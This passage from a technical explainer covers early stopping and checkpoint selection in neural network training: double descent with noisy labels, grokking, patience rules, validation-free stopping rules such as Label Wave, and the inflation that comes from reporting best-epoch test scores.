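If validation error followed test error in Iwase and colleagues' run, early stopping with a patience of 20 epochs would have ended training at epoch 32, while the error was still rising. It would have kept the checkpoint from epoch 12, which was the right one because the error never fell below its epoch 12 level during the second descent.

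With 2.5% to 5% random labels, the same rule could keep the wrong checkpoint because it would stop training during the rise, before the second descent, which ends lower.

A patience long enough for the error to start falling again may still be too short. In the middle row of the table above, the error reaches its first low at t = 1.1 and starts falling again at about t = 5, but it doesn't drop below that low until t = 43. The counter resets only on a new best score, so the patience has to cover the time from 1.1 to 43, almost 40 times as long as it took to reach the first low. For the largest perceptron above, a patience based on the loss would have to exceed 6,900 epochs just to reach the turning point.

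### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) discovered this late rise in test accuracy in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained a network on half of the table for an operation such as division modulo 97 and tested it on the other half. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to work out the structure from the examples alone.

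Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 updates, but validation accuracy barely moved for the first 100,000 and took almost a million to catch up. The network trained on half of the table's 9,312 entries in batches of 512, so an epoch took about ten updates. It had therefore memorised the training data by about epoch 100 and generalised at around epoch 100,000. Validation loss rose from about update 100 to update 100,000, so a patience rule based on either validation accuracy or validation loss would have stopped training before the network generalised.

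The delay depends strongly on the amount of data. Power and colleagues saw it when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could learn the rule. With larger sets, training and validation accuracy rose at more nearly the same time. In one task, when the training set was 25–30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%, so five such cuts would multiply it by between five and eight. With weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every update, the network needed less than half as much data as with most other changes to the training recipe.

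A flat validation curve does not guarantee that grokking will follow. On one of the operations, x³ + xy² + y, the network never generalised within the training budget, even when trained on 95% of the table.

Grokking is also weaker outside such tasks. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports it on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but only in a slightly non-standard set-up and to a lesser degree. Part of the delay may come from the size of the initial weights. In Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's kernel model, when these are large, the shared rule shows up in the predictions only after the model has memorised the random labels. If an ordinary image classifier started from ordinary initial weights and its validation accuracy has stopped improving, grokking is therefore a poor reason to keep training it.

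### A collapse after grokking

A network that has grokked can later lose test accuracy. Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, trained a small perceptron on 1,000 MNIST images, with initial weights eight times their usual size and no weight decay. Test accuracy peaked after about a million updates, or 200,000 epochs. By ten million updates it had fallen to about 50%, while training accuracy remained perfect. With weight decay, test accuracy fell slightly after the peak and then levelled off.

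In a follow-up, *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) found a similar collapse in a transformer trained on modular addition. They describe the collapse in both networks as a return to chance, but 50% accuracy on ten digits is well above the 10% expected from random guessing.

They looked for warning signs in the weights alone, without test data. If the entries of a layer's weight matrix are shuffled, the eigenvalues calculated from it should look like those of a random matrix, unless the entries themselves are unusual, for example because their average has moved far from zero. In the perceptron, neither hidden layer had outlying eigenvalues at 100,000 or one million updates. At ten million, the first hidden layer had 7.5 on average.

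That could be useful to someone who has a trained network but no held-out data. Anyone with a validation set can more simply measure accuracy. The collapse also came only after ten times as many updates as it took to reach the peak, so it matters mainly to people who train for a very long time in the hope of grokking.

### Language models that memorise wrong answers

In *Reason to Rote*, small transformers memorised wrong answers and still solved new problems almost perfectly. One learned to add four-digit numbers from 40,000 examples, 5% of which had answers wrong in every digit. Another learned to combine two facts, as in a question about the crush of someone's mentor, from a set of statements about invented people and 6,400 questions, 5% of which had wrong answers. By the end of training, both models gave the correct answer to nearly all validation problems and the wrong, memorised answer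 to nearly all corrupted ones. Results were similar with 2% and 10% wrong answers.

The addition model learned the rule first. After 4,000 updates, it gave the correct sum for almost all of the corrupted examples, although it had never seen those sums. It began memorising after about 5,000 updates.

Recalling an exception even relied partly on the ordinary calculation. On the two-fact questions, the researchers deleted the model's internal trace of the intermediate person, the mentor in the example above, from its activations. The model needs this trace to work out an answer but, in principle, not to recall a memorised one. Yet deleting it made the model noticeably worse at recalling the wrong answers it had memorised. In the addition model, neurons used in the ordinary calculation shifted their activity slightly to produce the memorised exceptions. Such small, specific adjustments would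 explain why the model got new sums right.

These results come from synthetic tasks with exact rules and little noise, and the measurements cover only the first part of the model's answer. The researchers expect validation accuracy to collapse eventually as the share of wrong answers grows.

### Signs and a decision table

Someone who knows roughly how many labels are wrong can tell from the training log whether memorisation is doing harm. Suppose that about 10% of the labels are wrong and training accuracy has reached 97%. Even if the network has fitted every correct label, it must also have fitted at least 70% of the wrong ones. If validation accuracy has held steady up to that point, most of the possible damage should already have appeared, and continuing is probably safe. If validation accuracy has been falling since training accuracy passed 90%, training to the end could beat stopping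 early only through a second descent in validation error, which is unlikely to be worth waiting for at 10% noise.

The share of wrong labels is the most important thing to estimate, because raising it from 5% to 10% changed whether the standard ResNet-18 did as well or better when trained to the end. More data moves the best epoch later, as it did in adversarial training with generated images. The rows below describe the conditions of particular experiments, so a case that falls between two of them needs at least one long trial run.

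| Network | Wrong labels | Data | Training budget | Most accurate checkpoint | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image classifier, most sizes | None | Tens of thousands of images | Until training accuracy nears 100% | The last, or within a few tenths of a point of it | Baygorrea and Gomes; Stephenson and Lee |
| Shallow perceptron | 20% or more | 60,000 images | Past memorisation | An early one, often by more than 10 points | Baygorrea and Gomes |
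| Deep convolutional network, at least 10 weights per image, two classes | About 10% | 6,000 to 7,000 images | Hundreds of epochs or more | The last, or close to it | Boncoraglio and Zdeborová |
| ResNet-18 of standard width, ten classes | 2.5% to 5% | 50,000 images | Long enough for the second descent | The last; in a shorter run, the first low | Stephenson and Lee |
| ResNet-18 of standard width, ten classes | 10% or more | 50,000 images | Any | The first low | Stephenson and Lee; Iwase and colleagues |
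| Small transformer, task with an exact rule | None | Barely enough to learn the rule | Up to a million updates | A very late one | Power and colleagues |
| Small transformer, task with an exact rule | 2% to 10% | Thousands of examples | Past memorisation | The last is nearly perfect | *Reason to Rote* |
| Small perceptron, very large initial weights, no weight decay | None | 1,000 images | Ten million updates | One from around a million updates | Prakash and Martin |

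## Choosing a stopping rule

Anyone who doesn't keep the final epoch by default has to decide how many examples to hold out, which quantity to compute on them, how long to wait for it to improve, and whether to stop training at that point or finish the run and pick a checkpoint afterwards. The first two decisions matter in every run, while the last two matter most when compute is limited.

### How much data to hold out

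A larger validation set leaves fewer examples for training. In *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025) measured the effect on test accuracy, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric label noise. They held out between 5% and 30% of the 50,000 training images, trained on the rest and used the held-out images to choose the checkpoint. They compared this with training on all the images and stopping with Label Wave, a rule that needs no validation set. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

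| Images held out | None (Label Wave) | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 81.6 | 80.3 | 79.9 | 78.9 | 77.4 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 51.0 | 49.7 | 48.4 | 46.0 | 43.7 |

Holding out 2,500 images lowered accuracy by about 1.3 points on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Holding out 15,000 lowered it by 4.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.3 points on CIFAR-100, which starts with only 500 training images per class.

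These losses come from both training on fewer images and picking the wrong checkpoint. Baygorrea and Gomes isolated the second effect by taking their validation images from the test set, so that every network trained on all 60,000 images. With up to 60% wrong labels, the checkpoint chosen using 500 validation images was 0.4 to 0.5 points below the peak, and the one chosen using 5,000 was 0.2 to 0.4 points below. The size of the validation set mattered much more with 80% wrong labels, where the loss was 3.8 points with 500 images and 0.8 points with 5,000.

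A few hundred images can be enough to avoid a thirty-point fall in accuracy, but telling apart two checkpoints that differ by one point takes more. When both are scored on the same n images, only the images that one checkpoint gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. If these are a fraction f of the set, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about √(f/n). With f = 5%, a one-point difference equals two standard errors when n is about 2,000. Using a smaller set will often lead to choosing the wrong checkpoint, but the loss in accuracy is then only about a point.

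### Which quantity to watch

Stopping rules usually track validation accuracy or validation loss, and one can improve while the other worsens. Venter, Theunissen and Davel (2021), in *Pre-interpolation Loss Behaviour in Neural Networks*, trained 95 small networks on 5,000 MNIST images until they fitted every training label. After the epoch with the lowest validation loss, the narrowest networks got worse on both measures. In the wider ones, validation loss and accuracy tended to rise together.

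Venter and colleagues followed the loss of each validation image in four networks. The loss kept falling for the vast majority of images but rose to extreme values for a small minority, which were mostly the same images throughout the run. Some weights also grew, especially after the networks had fitted most of the training images. Larger weights tend to produce more extreme class scores, so the networks become more confident in both their correct answers and their mistakes.

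Suppose that a network sorts 1,000 validation images into two classes and has the same confidence in every prediction. At epoch 10 it gets 950 right with a confidence of 90%. At epoch 50 it gets 955 right with a confidence of 99.9%. The average cross-entropy is

epoch 10: 0.95 × 0.105 + 0.05 × 2.30 = 0.215

epoch 50: 0.955 × 0.001 + 0.045 × 6.91 = 0.312.

Between epochs 10 and 50, accuracy rises by half a point and the loss rises by almost 50%. At epoch 50, the 45 wrong predictions account for more than 99% of the loss. A stopping rule based on loss would keep the model from epoch 10, while one based on accuracy would keep the model from epoch 50.

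Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, propose a criterion that resolves this conflict. They split the loss into refinement error and calibration error. Refinement error is the loss that would remain after the best possible remapping of the network's probabilities, and it measures how well the predictions distinguish the classes. Calibration error is the rest, which comes from confidence that is too high or too low. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, refinement error, calibration error and total loss each reached their minimum at a different epoch.

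Calibration error is easy to reduce after training, so they recommend ignoring it when choosing the epoch. The standard tool is temperature scaling, which replaces each probability p_k by

p_k^β / (p_1^β + … + p_K^β),

where K is the number of classes and the same β applies to every image. The experimenter fits β on the validation set by minimising the loss. A β below 1 lowers the network's confidence and a β above 1 raises it, but the top class never changes, so accuracy stays the same. At every epoch, one fits β, records the validation loss after scaling, and finally keeps the epoch where that number is lowest.

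In the example, the best β at epoch 10 is 1.34, which raises the network's confidence from 90% to 95%, and at epoch 50 it is 0.44, which lowers it from 99.9% to 95.5%. The loss after scaling is lower at epoch 50 (0.184) than at epoch 10 (0.199), so this criterion agrees with accuracy. The network must then be used with its β, because without it the probabilities at epoch 50 are worse than those at epoch 10.

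Berta and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a wider residual network ten times each on three image datasets, holding out 10% of the training set for validation. Choosing the epoch by validation loss and then applying temperature scaling lowered the test loss. Choosing the epoch by the validation loss after scaling lowered it further, and did so more consistently than choosing by accuracy. On tables of numerical and categorical data, choosing by the scaled loss helped on most datasets with at least 10,000 examples, while results on smaller ones were noisier. Choosing by accuracy often gave a poor test loss there, even after scaling.

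Accuracy is a reasonable criterion for someone who needs only the predicted class. Someone who will use the probabilities, for example to rank patients by risk, has good reason to use the scaled loss.

### How much patience

The patience rule depends on a score v(t), measured on the validation set after epoch t and arranged so that higher is better. With patience T and a maximum of E epochs, training ends at the first epoch t for which either t = E, or t > T and

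v(t − T) ≥ max(v(t − T + 1), …, v(t)).

In Apicella and colleagues' formulation, training stops when none of the last T epochs scored higher than the epoch just before them. They point out that a tie doesn't count as an improvement. The rule keeps the checkpoint with the highest score up to that point.

The table applies the rule to a run of ten epochs.

| Epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
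|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy (%) | 60 | 68 | 72 | 71 | 71.5 | 74 | 73 | 72 | 70 | 69 |
| Epochs since the last new best | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

With a patience of 2, training stops at epoch 5 and the rule keeps epoch 3, at 72%. The rise from 71% to 71.5% doesn't reset the count because 71.5% is below the best score of 72%. Choosing the best epoch after the full run gives epoch 6, at 74%, while the final epoch scores 69%. A patience of 3 also selects epoch 6, but it stops training at epoch 9, which saves only one epoch.

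The patience must be at least as long as the longest wait between a best score and the next improvement that matters, which is three epochs in this run. This wait is unknown before training, but one full-length trial run on similar data gives an estimate. If test error falls a second time, the wait can last thousands of epochs.

The learning-rate schedule also sets a minimum patience, because accuracy often jumps just after the rate is cut. If the best score so far comes at epoch 30 and the first cut is due at epoch 60, a patience of 20 epochs ends the run at epoch 50, before the jump. The simplest fix is to start counting epochs without improvement only after the last planned cut.

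A patience set in epochs also allows fewer weight updates on smaller datasets. Apicella and colleagues' smallest tabular datasets had about 765 training examples, so with batches of 64, their patience of 20 epochs was 240 updates. With 45,000 images and batches of 128, 20 epochs are about 7,000 updates. On small datasets it makes more sense to set the patience in updates.

### Stopping, or selecting afterwards

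In 1998, Lutz Prechelt compared 14 stopping criteria based on validation error and distinguished the epoch at which training ends from the epoch that supplies the final weights. Apicella and colleagues asked whether the best quantity for ranking checkpoints is also the best for deciding when to stop training.

They trained networks with one hidden layer on 26 tabular datasets for up to 20,000 epochs. The networks had between 0.3 and 50 weights per training example. They also trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. For each run, they measured the relative gap

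(best test score in the full run − test score of the kept checkpoint) / best test score in the full run.

A gap of 18% means, for example, that the rule kept a checkpoint with 65.6% accuracy when the best in the run had 80%.

They also tried alternatives to cross-entropy as the training loss, including C-Loss, which is bounded. With two classes, C-Loss can't exceed 1 for any image, however confident the mistake, whereas cross-entropy has no upper limit. The table gives the 95th percentile of the gap in test accuracy, in per cent, so one run in twenty had a larger gap than the figure shown. The column headings give the validation criterion.

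| Data and training loss | Selecting afterwards: cross-entropy | C-Loss | Accuracy | Patience of 20: cross-entropy | C-Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular, cross-entropy | 12.5 | 19.3 | 10.4 | 17.1 | 16.3 | 19.8 |
| Tabular, C-Loss | 36.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 47.7 |
| Images, cross-entropy | 18.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 18.3 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Images, C-Loss | 43.2 | 7.5 | 5.1 | 90.4 | 20.5 | 14.0 |

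When the full run was available, accuracy was the best criterion or close to it in every row. When accuracy was also used to decide when to stop, its gap on the tabular data almost doubled under cross-entropy training and grew sixfold under C-Loss training. Macro-F1, which averages per-class scores equally, was the worst case. For image networks trained with C-Loss, the 95th percentile of macro-F1's gap rose from 3.7% with selection after the full run to 97.2% with patience-based stopping.

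Accuracy is probably a poor signal for when to stop training because it changes in steps. A tabular dataset with 1,000 examples leaves about 135 for validation, so each step is about 0.7 percentage points. Accuracy can stay at or below its best value for 20 short epochs while the network is still learning. Loss changes with every weight update, so it can show smaller improvements.

Cross-entropy was a poor criterion for the image networks under both procedures, and when the networks were trained with cross-entropy, its gap was 18.3% in each. This would happen if validation loss reached its minimum early and then rose while accuracy kept improving, as in Venter and colleagues' wider networks. The bounded C-Loss did about ten times better on the same runs, which is consistent with a few confident errors dominating the average cross-entropy.

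The gaps overstate how much a practitioner loses, because they are measured against the highest of thousands of test scores, and on the smallest datasets each score comes from only about 100 examples. Even a perfect stopping rule would show a gap. Apicella and colleagues also kept the optimizer, learning rate and patience fixed. Neither the ratio of weights to examples nor class separability, measured with the GDV, predicted which datasets would have large gaps.

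If there is enough compute for the full run, it is safer to finish it, save checkpoints and select one by validation accuracy or by the scaled loss. Otherwise, a smooth loss with long patience can determine when to stop, and accuracy can then be used to rank the saved epochs. Apicella and colleagues suggest studying such combinations but haven't tested them.

Under heavy label noise, stopping early loses little performance and avoids many epochs of training. Baygorrea and Gomes's noisy MNIST runs peaked around epoch 5, so a patience of 10 would have stopped them after about 15 of the 200 epochs.

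### Stopping without clean labels

If the training labels contain errors, a validation set split off from them usually does too. It can still rank checkpoints. Suppose that a fraction r of the labels is wrong, with the errors spread evenly over the other K − 1 classes, and that a checkpoint has accuracy A on the true labels of new images. Its expected accuracy on the noisy labels is

A × (1 − r) + (1 − A) × r / (K − 1).

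The first term counts correct predictions with a correct label. The second counts wrong predictions that happen to match a wrong label. With ten classes and r = 40%, checkpoints with true accuracies of 96.5% and 65.9% score about 58% and 41%. Both scores look poor, but they rank the checkpoints correctly, and 58% is close to the 60% that a perfect classifier would get.

The noise does shrink differences in accuracy: a one-point change in true accuracy changes the noisy score by 1 − rK/(K − 1) points, which is 0.56 points at r = 40% and only 0.11 at r = 80%. With 500 validation images and 80% wrong labels, one image shifts the estimated true accuracy by 1.8 points, which helps explain why the small validation sets did badly there.

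The formula fails when label errors follow a pattern. If many 3s carry the label 4, a network that learns to call those 3s "4" gains accuracy on noisy validation labels but loses accuracy on true labels. Ranking by noisy validation accuracy still works as long as the correct label is the most common for each kind of image, but the differences in accuracy are smaller. Human annotators' mistakes on ambiguous pictures can break this condition for some groups of images, and a validation set labelled the same way would not reveal this.

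Other rules need no validation set. After each epoch, Label Wave counts the training images whose predicted class has changed since the previous epoch. Suppose the counts after epochs 2 to 6 are 9,000, 6,000, 4,500, 5,200 and 6,100. The first minimum is at epoch 4, so with a patience of 2 the rule ends training at epoch 6 and keeps the model from epoch 4. Label Wave averages the counts over the last few epochs to reduce the effect of random fluctuations.

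The count of changed predictions falls at first because the network settles on the common patterns. It rises again when the network starts to fit wrong labels, which also disturbs its predictions for correctly labelled images. Yuan and colleagues found that the share of correctly labelled training images that their ResNet-18 classified correctly for eight epochs in a row fell below half after test accuracy peaked. Much later the count falls again as the network settles on the memorised labels, so only the first minimum is useful for choosing when to stop.

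Yuan and colleagues tested the rule with 10% to 80% wrong labels, several architectures and optimizers, and at least eight image and text datasets. The reported test accuracy at the selected epoch was always within one percentage point of the peak. Two of these results need correcting because the selected checkpoints have a higher average accuracy than the supposed maximum, which is impossible if both come from the same runs.

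Baygorrea and Gomes compared Label Wave with noisy validation and with a rule of their own based on statistical complexity. For a prediction p over K classes, complexity is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1:

S = −(sum of p_k ln p_k) / ln K and D = (sum of p_k² − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K).

S is high when the network is unsure and D is high when it is confident, so their product, the complexity, is zero for both a uniform guess and complete certainty. With ten classes, complexity is highest when the top class has a probability of about 76%. The rule keeps the epoch at which average complexity over the training images peaks.

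The table shows how many points of test accuracy each rule lost relative to the peak, averaged over ten MNIST runs, for different shares of wrong labels.

| Rule | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy validation, 5,000 images | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Noisy validation, 1,000 images | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Label Wave, no averaging, patience 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
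| Label Wave, average of 3 epochs, patience 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Peak of complexity | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 31.0 | 60.0 |
| Plateau of the training loss | 0.8 | 12.1 | 28.9 | 50.2 | 65.1 |

With 20% or 40% wrong labels, stopping by noisy validation, Label Wave or the complexity peak lost 0.1 to 0.4 points. The complexity rule failed outside that range. With correct labels, the network was already about 95% confident after one epoch, so complexity peaked at once and the rule stopped too early. With 60% or more wrong labels, confidence rose only as the network memorised, so complexity peaked around epochs 20 to 32, long after test accuracy peaked.

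The last row shows the risk of stopping when the training loss levels off, which Baygorrea and Gomes defined as a drop of less than 1% over five epochs. By then, the network had memorised most of the wrong labels.

Label Wave did nearly as well as noisy validation without giving up any training data. However, Yuan and colleagues say it isn't applicable when few or no labels are wrong, because the count of changed predictions then has no meaningful rise. It lost only half a point on clean MNIST, but accuracy on harder datasets climbs for longer, so stopping at an accidental early minimum could lose more accuracy there. Someone who doesn't know whether the labels are noisy is therefore better off with a validation set, even a noisy one.

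Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Optimization Variance*, decide when to stop by measuring how much training batches disagree. At each epoch, they compute the class scores the network would give 1,000 training images after a single update from each of several random batches, applied separately. Optimization variance is the variance of these scores across batches, divided by their average squared size. A high value means the network's output depends strongly on which batch came last. They averaged the measure over ten epochs and used a patience of 10. On three image datasets with 10% or 20% label noise, the chosen epoch was usually close to the one that early stopping on test accuracy would have picked. In some runs the epoch was far off, but test error was still close. The measure also followed test accuracy when no labels were wrong, which is an advantage over Label Wave, but it takes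 more computation because every measurement requires several trial updates.

Forouzesh and colleagues study the related problem of choosing among many trained networks. They keep networks with high training accuracy whose loss on a randomly labelled batch drops little after one update on that batch, a sign that they are slow to memorise. With 50% label noise on CIFAR-10, the networks they kept had an average test accuracy of 76.2%, compared with 77.9% for networks chosen with knowledge of which training labels were wrong.

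### Retraining on all the data

Once a validation set has been used to choose the best epoch, its examples could help train the final network. The common approach is to train a new network on all the data for that number of epochs. Yuan and colleagues' figures suggest a gain of up to about 1.3 points when 5% of the data was held out, and several points when 30% was.

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed optimization variance partly for this reason, point out that the best epoch on the reduced training set may not be the best on the full one. One reason is that an epoch on the full set contains more updates. With batches of 128, an epoch takes 352 updates on 45,000 images and 391 on 50,000, so 30 epochs take about 11% more updates on the full set. Whether to keep the same number of epochs or updates depends on what limits the run. The time to learn shared patterns depends mainly on the number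 of updates, but the time to memorise individual examples grows with the size of the training set. Keeping the number of epochs and the learning-rate schedule therefore seems the better default, and the difference is small when 10% of the images are held out.

The new network also has a different random start and a different order of batches, and no validation data are left to check it. How much this matters depends on how sharp the accuracy peak is. In Baygorrea and Gomes's runs, stopping one epoch early or late would do little harm with 40% wrong labels. With 80%, stopping one or two epochs too late could lower accuracy by several points, which is probably more than the extra data would add.

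Repeating the first step with several validation splits shows how much the best epoch varies. If it ranges from 28 to 33 on a flat validation curve, retraining for 30 epochs is safe. If it ranges from 3 to 9 on a steep curve, it is better to keep the network that was evaluated on the validation set.

### Alternatives to stopping

Dropout, altered copies of the training images and penalties on large weights also limit how closely a network fits its data. Early stopping produces every candidate checkpoint in a single run, whereas each new penalty strength requires another run.

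Light weight decay doesn't replace early stopping. When Baygorrea and Gomes added weight decay of 0.0001 to their MNIST runs, test accuracy still fell by an average of 39.5 points after its peak, compared with 40.3 without it. They didn't try stronger penalties. In Rice and colleagues' adversarial training, weight penalties and data augmentation didn't replace early stopping either.

Regularisation raises peak test accuracy, so it combines well with early stopping. Yuan and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels and added one measure after another. Batch normalisation rescales each layer's activations during training, and mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

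| Training recipe | Peak test epoch | Epoch chosen by Label Wave |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| With batch normalisation, crops and rotations | 81.8 | 81.6 |
| The same with dropout | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| The same with mixup instead of dropout | 83.1 | 82.4 |
| The same with both | 84.1 | 83.7 |

The recipe changed the peak by 17 points, while the epoch chosen within each recipe was never more than 0.7 points below the best. Methods designed for wrong labels improve accuracy further. Early-learning regularisation, which adds a loss term that keeps correctly labelled images contributing to the gradient, reached 90.5% with Label Wave on CIFAR-10, compared with 81.6% for ordinary cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 51.0% to 65.4%. When many labels are known to be wrong, changing the loss or removing the mislabelled images is likely to improve accuracy more than refining the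 stopping rule.

Weight averaging, another candidate, keeps a running average of the weights instead of using those from a single epoch. For example, after each update, the new average can be 0.999 times the old average plus 0.001 times the new weights. This smooths out jitter between neighbouring epochs, so the choice of epoch matters less on a flat curve.

Weight averaging is unlikely to prevent a steep fall, though. An average with a factor of 0.999 mostly reflects roughly the last thousand updates, which is about four epochs in Baygorrea and Gomes's runs. At epoch 200 it would therefore come almost entirely from weights saved long after most of the memorisation. Stern and colleagues' method of averaging predictions from several epochs reaches back further, but like selecting a single epoch, it needs saved checkpoints and a validation set.

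## Reporting best-epoch and final-epoch results without inflating them

Many researchers report the highest test accuracy that any epoch of a training run reached. That figure usually overstates the network's accuracy on new data, by anything from a fraction of a point to half of the reported score.

### How much luck the highest score contains

A checkpoint's test accuracy is an estimate of its true accuracy, which is what it would score on an unlimited supply of similar items. The estimate varies by chance with the items in the test set. Its standard error, the typical size of this chance variation, is √(a(1 − a)/n) for n items and a true accuracy of a. For 1,000 items and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points.

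If a run produces 20 checkpoints that are all truly 90% accurate, and the errors in their measured scores are independent, their average score will be close to 90%. But the highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean. With a standard error of 0.95 percentage points, the highest score will on average be about 1.87 × 0.95 = 1.8 points too high, so a paper that reports it would give an accuracy of about 91.8% instead of 90%.

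Checkpoints of one run aren't independent, though. They find the same items hard, and, as when choosing on a validation set, only the fraction f of items that one of two checkpoints gets right and the other gets wrong affects which comes out on top. If every pair disagrees equally often, the bias is about

g(M) × √(f / 2n),

where g(M) is the average highest value among M draws from a standard bell curve. Two checkpoints with 90% accuracy and unrelated mistakes disagree on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of items, which gives the 1.8 points again. If they disagree on only 5%, the bias is 0.9 points. The table gives the bias in points for equally good checkpoints with 90% accuracy.

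| Checkpoints compared | 1,000 items, unrelated mistakes | 1,000 items, 5% disagreement | 10,000 items, unrelated mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 200 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

Even networks with different architectures make similar mistakes. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, versus the 62% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. This similarity reduces f from 38% to 15% and the bias by more than a third.

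Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, measured the bias when choosing among eight settings of one language model. When every setting answered the same 64 exam questions, the winner's score was on average 3.1 points above the true accuracy of the best setting. It was 3.5 points above the true accuracy of the setting that won, which wasn't always the best one. When each setting had its own eight questions, the 3.1 points rose to 18.9. They also proved an upper bound on the bias for any noise distribution in which no two scores are negatively correlated. For M scores, the bound is (M − 1)/M times the square root of the summed variances, which is 4.0 points for the 20 checkpoints above.

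*A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) proves that the bias is largest when all the candidates are equally good. It shrinks when one candidate is truly better, and for equally good candidates it roughly halves when the test set becomes four times as large. On a steep accuracy curve, such as those of Baygorrea and Gomes's networks with wrong labels, only a few epochs near the peak are close to the best, and a fall of 30 points is too large to be luck. When the curve is flat, hundreds of epochs are close to the best, and the gain from picking one of them may be only luck. Flat curves are typical of clean benchmarks, where papers often claim improvements of a point or less.

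Very small test sets make this inflation severe. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training language models with reinforcement learning, puts the margin of error at 16 percentage points for 36 test items and 4.4 for 500. One peak score of 66.7% fell to 55.6% in a later evaluation.

### How the choice of epoch changes a comparison

Reporting the highest score across epochs can change how methods rank, because some methods gain more from it than others. The gain is larger for methods whose accuracy varies more from epoch to epoch, and for methods that train for longer or that their developers test more often.

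Goyal, Law and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Point Cloud Shape Classification with a Simple and Effective Baseline*, measured this for four networks that classify 3D objects from sets of points, using the same data augmentation and loss for all four. For the final models, they tuned the length of training on a validation set, then retrained on all the training data. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

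| Network | Highest test accuracy in the run | Final model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 89.7 | 89.0 | 0.7 |
| PointNet++ | 91.0 | 89.8 | 1.2 |
| DGCNN | 90.5 | 90.0 | 0.5 |
| RSCNN | 90.4 | 89.4 | 1.0 |

PointNet++ beats DGCNN by half a point on best-epoch score but trails it by 0.2 points on final-epoch score. The final scores remove the evidence that PointNet++ is better, but they don't establish that DGCNN is, because the 0.2-point gap is smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

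The published results had mixed final-epoch and best-epoch reporting. PointNet and PointNet++ reported the final model's accuracy, while the newer DGCNN and RSCNN tested after every epoch and reported the highest score. RSCNN also averaged its predictions over randomly rescaled copies of each test object, repeated this 300 times and reported the best result, which is selection on the test set even though the weights don't change.

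Larger reversals have occurred elsewhere. In adversarial training, early stopping made methods perform about equally well, and in noisy-label papers the reversals appear between the best-epoch and last-epoch columns.

### Searching more checkpoints on the same test items

Three audits published in 2026 measured how much of the gain from choosing an epoch carries over to other data. Suo, Wang and Li (2026), in *Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition*, studied networks that classify a person's emotion from electrical brain activity recorded while the person watches film clips. They trained every network for 80 epochs, saved every checkpoint, and varied how many evenly spaced checkpoints a researcher could choose from.

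They split the held-out clips into two pools, A and B. They chose the most accurate checkpoint on A and scored it on both pools, then did the same starting from B. The score on the pool used for selection is the one a paper would report if it chose its epoch on the test set. The score on the other pool measures how accurate the chosen checkpoint is on clips that weren't used to choose it.

In one experiment, with 300 runs from 15 participants, all clips came from the same recording session. In the other, with 276 runs on three datasets, the network trained on one of a participant's sessions and the two pools came from another. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, when the number of available checkpoints rose from 5 to 80.

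| Test clips from | Dataset | Network | Selecting pool | Other pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same session | SEED | Graph network | +6.2 | −1.2 |
| Same session | SEED | Perceptron | +2.0 | −0.2 |
| Different session | SEED | Graph network | +8.1 | +4.5 |
| Different session | SEED | Perceptron | +5.1 | +4.2 |
| Different session | SEED-IV | Graph network | +8.0 | +4.3 |
| Different session | SEED-IV | Perceptron | +6.2 | +2.2 |
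| Different session | SEED-V | Graph network | +9.1 | +2.8 |
| Different session | SEED-V | Perceptron | +4.7 | +0.2 |

Within one session, none of the gain carried over. Each pool contained only three clips, cut into many short windows. Windows from the same clip resemble each other, so the test set is effectively much smaller than its number of windows, which probably explains why the bias is so large.

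In a different session, the graph network kept a little over half of its gain on SEED and SEED-IV, and 30% on SEED-V. Some epochs really did suit the new session better, and its labels helped to find them, but someone using the network on a new recording wouldn't have those labels. When Suo and colleagues instead used a separate validation session to choose from 80 checkpoints rather than 5, the larger number made no clear difference in any of the six cases.

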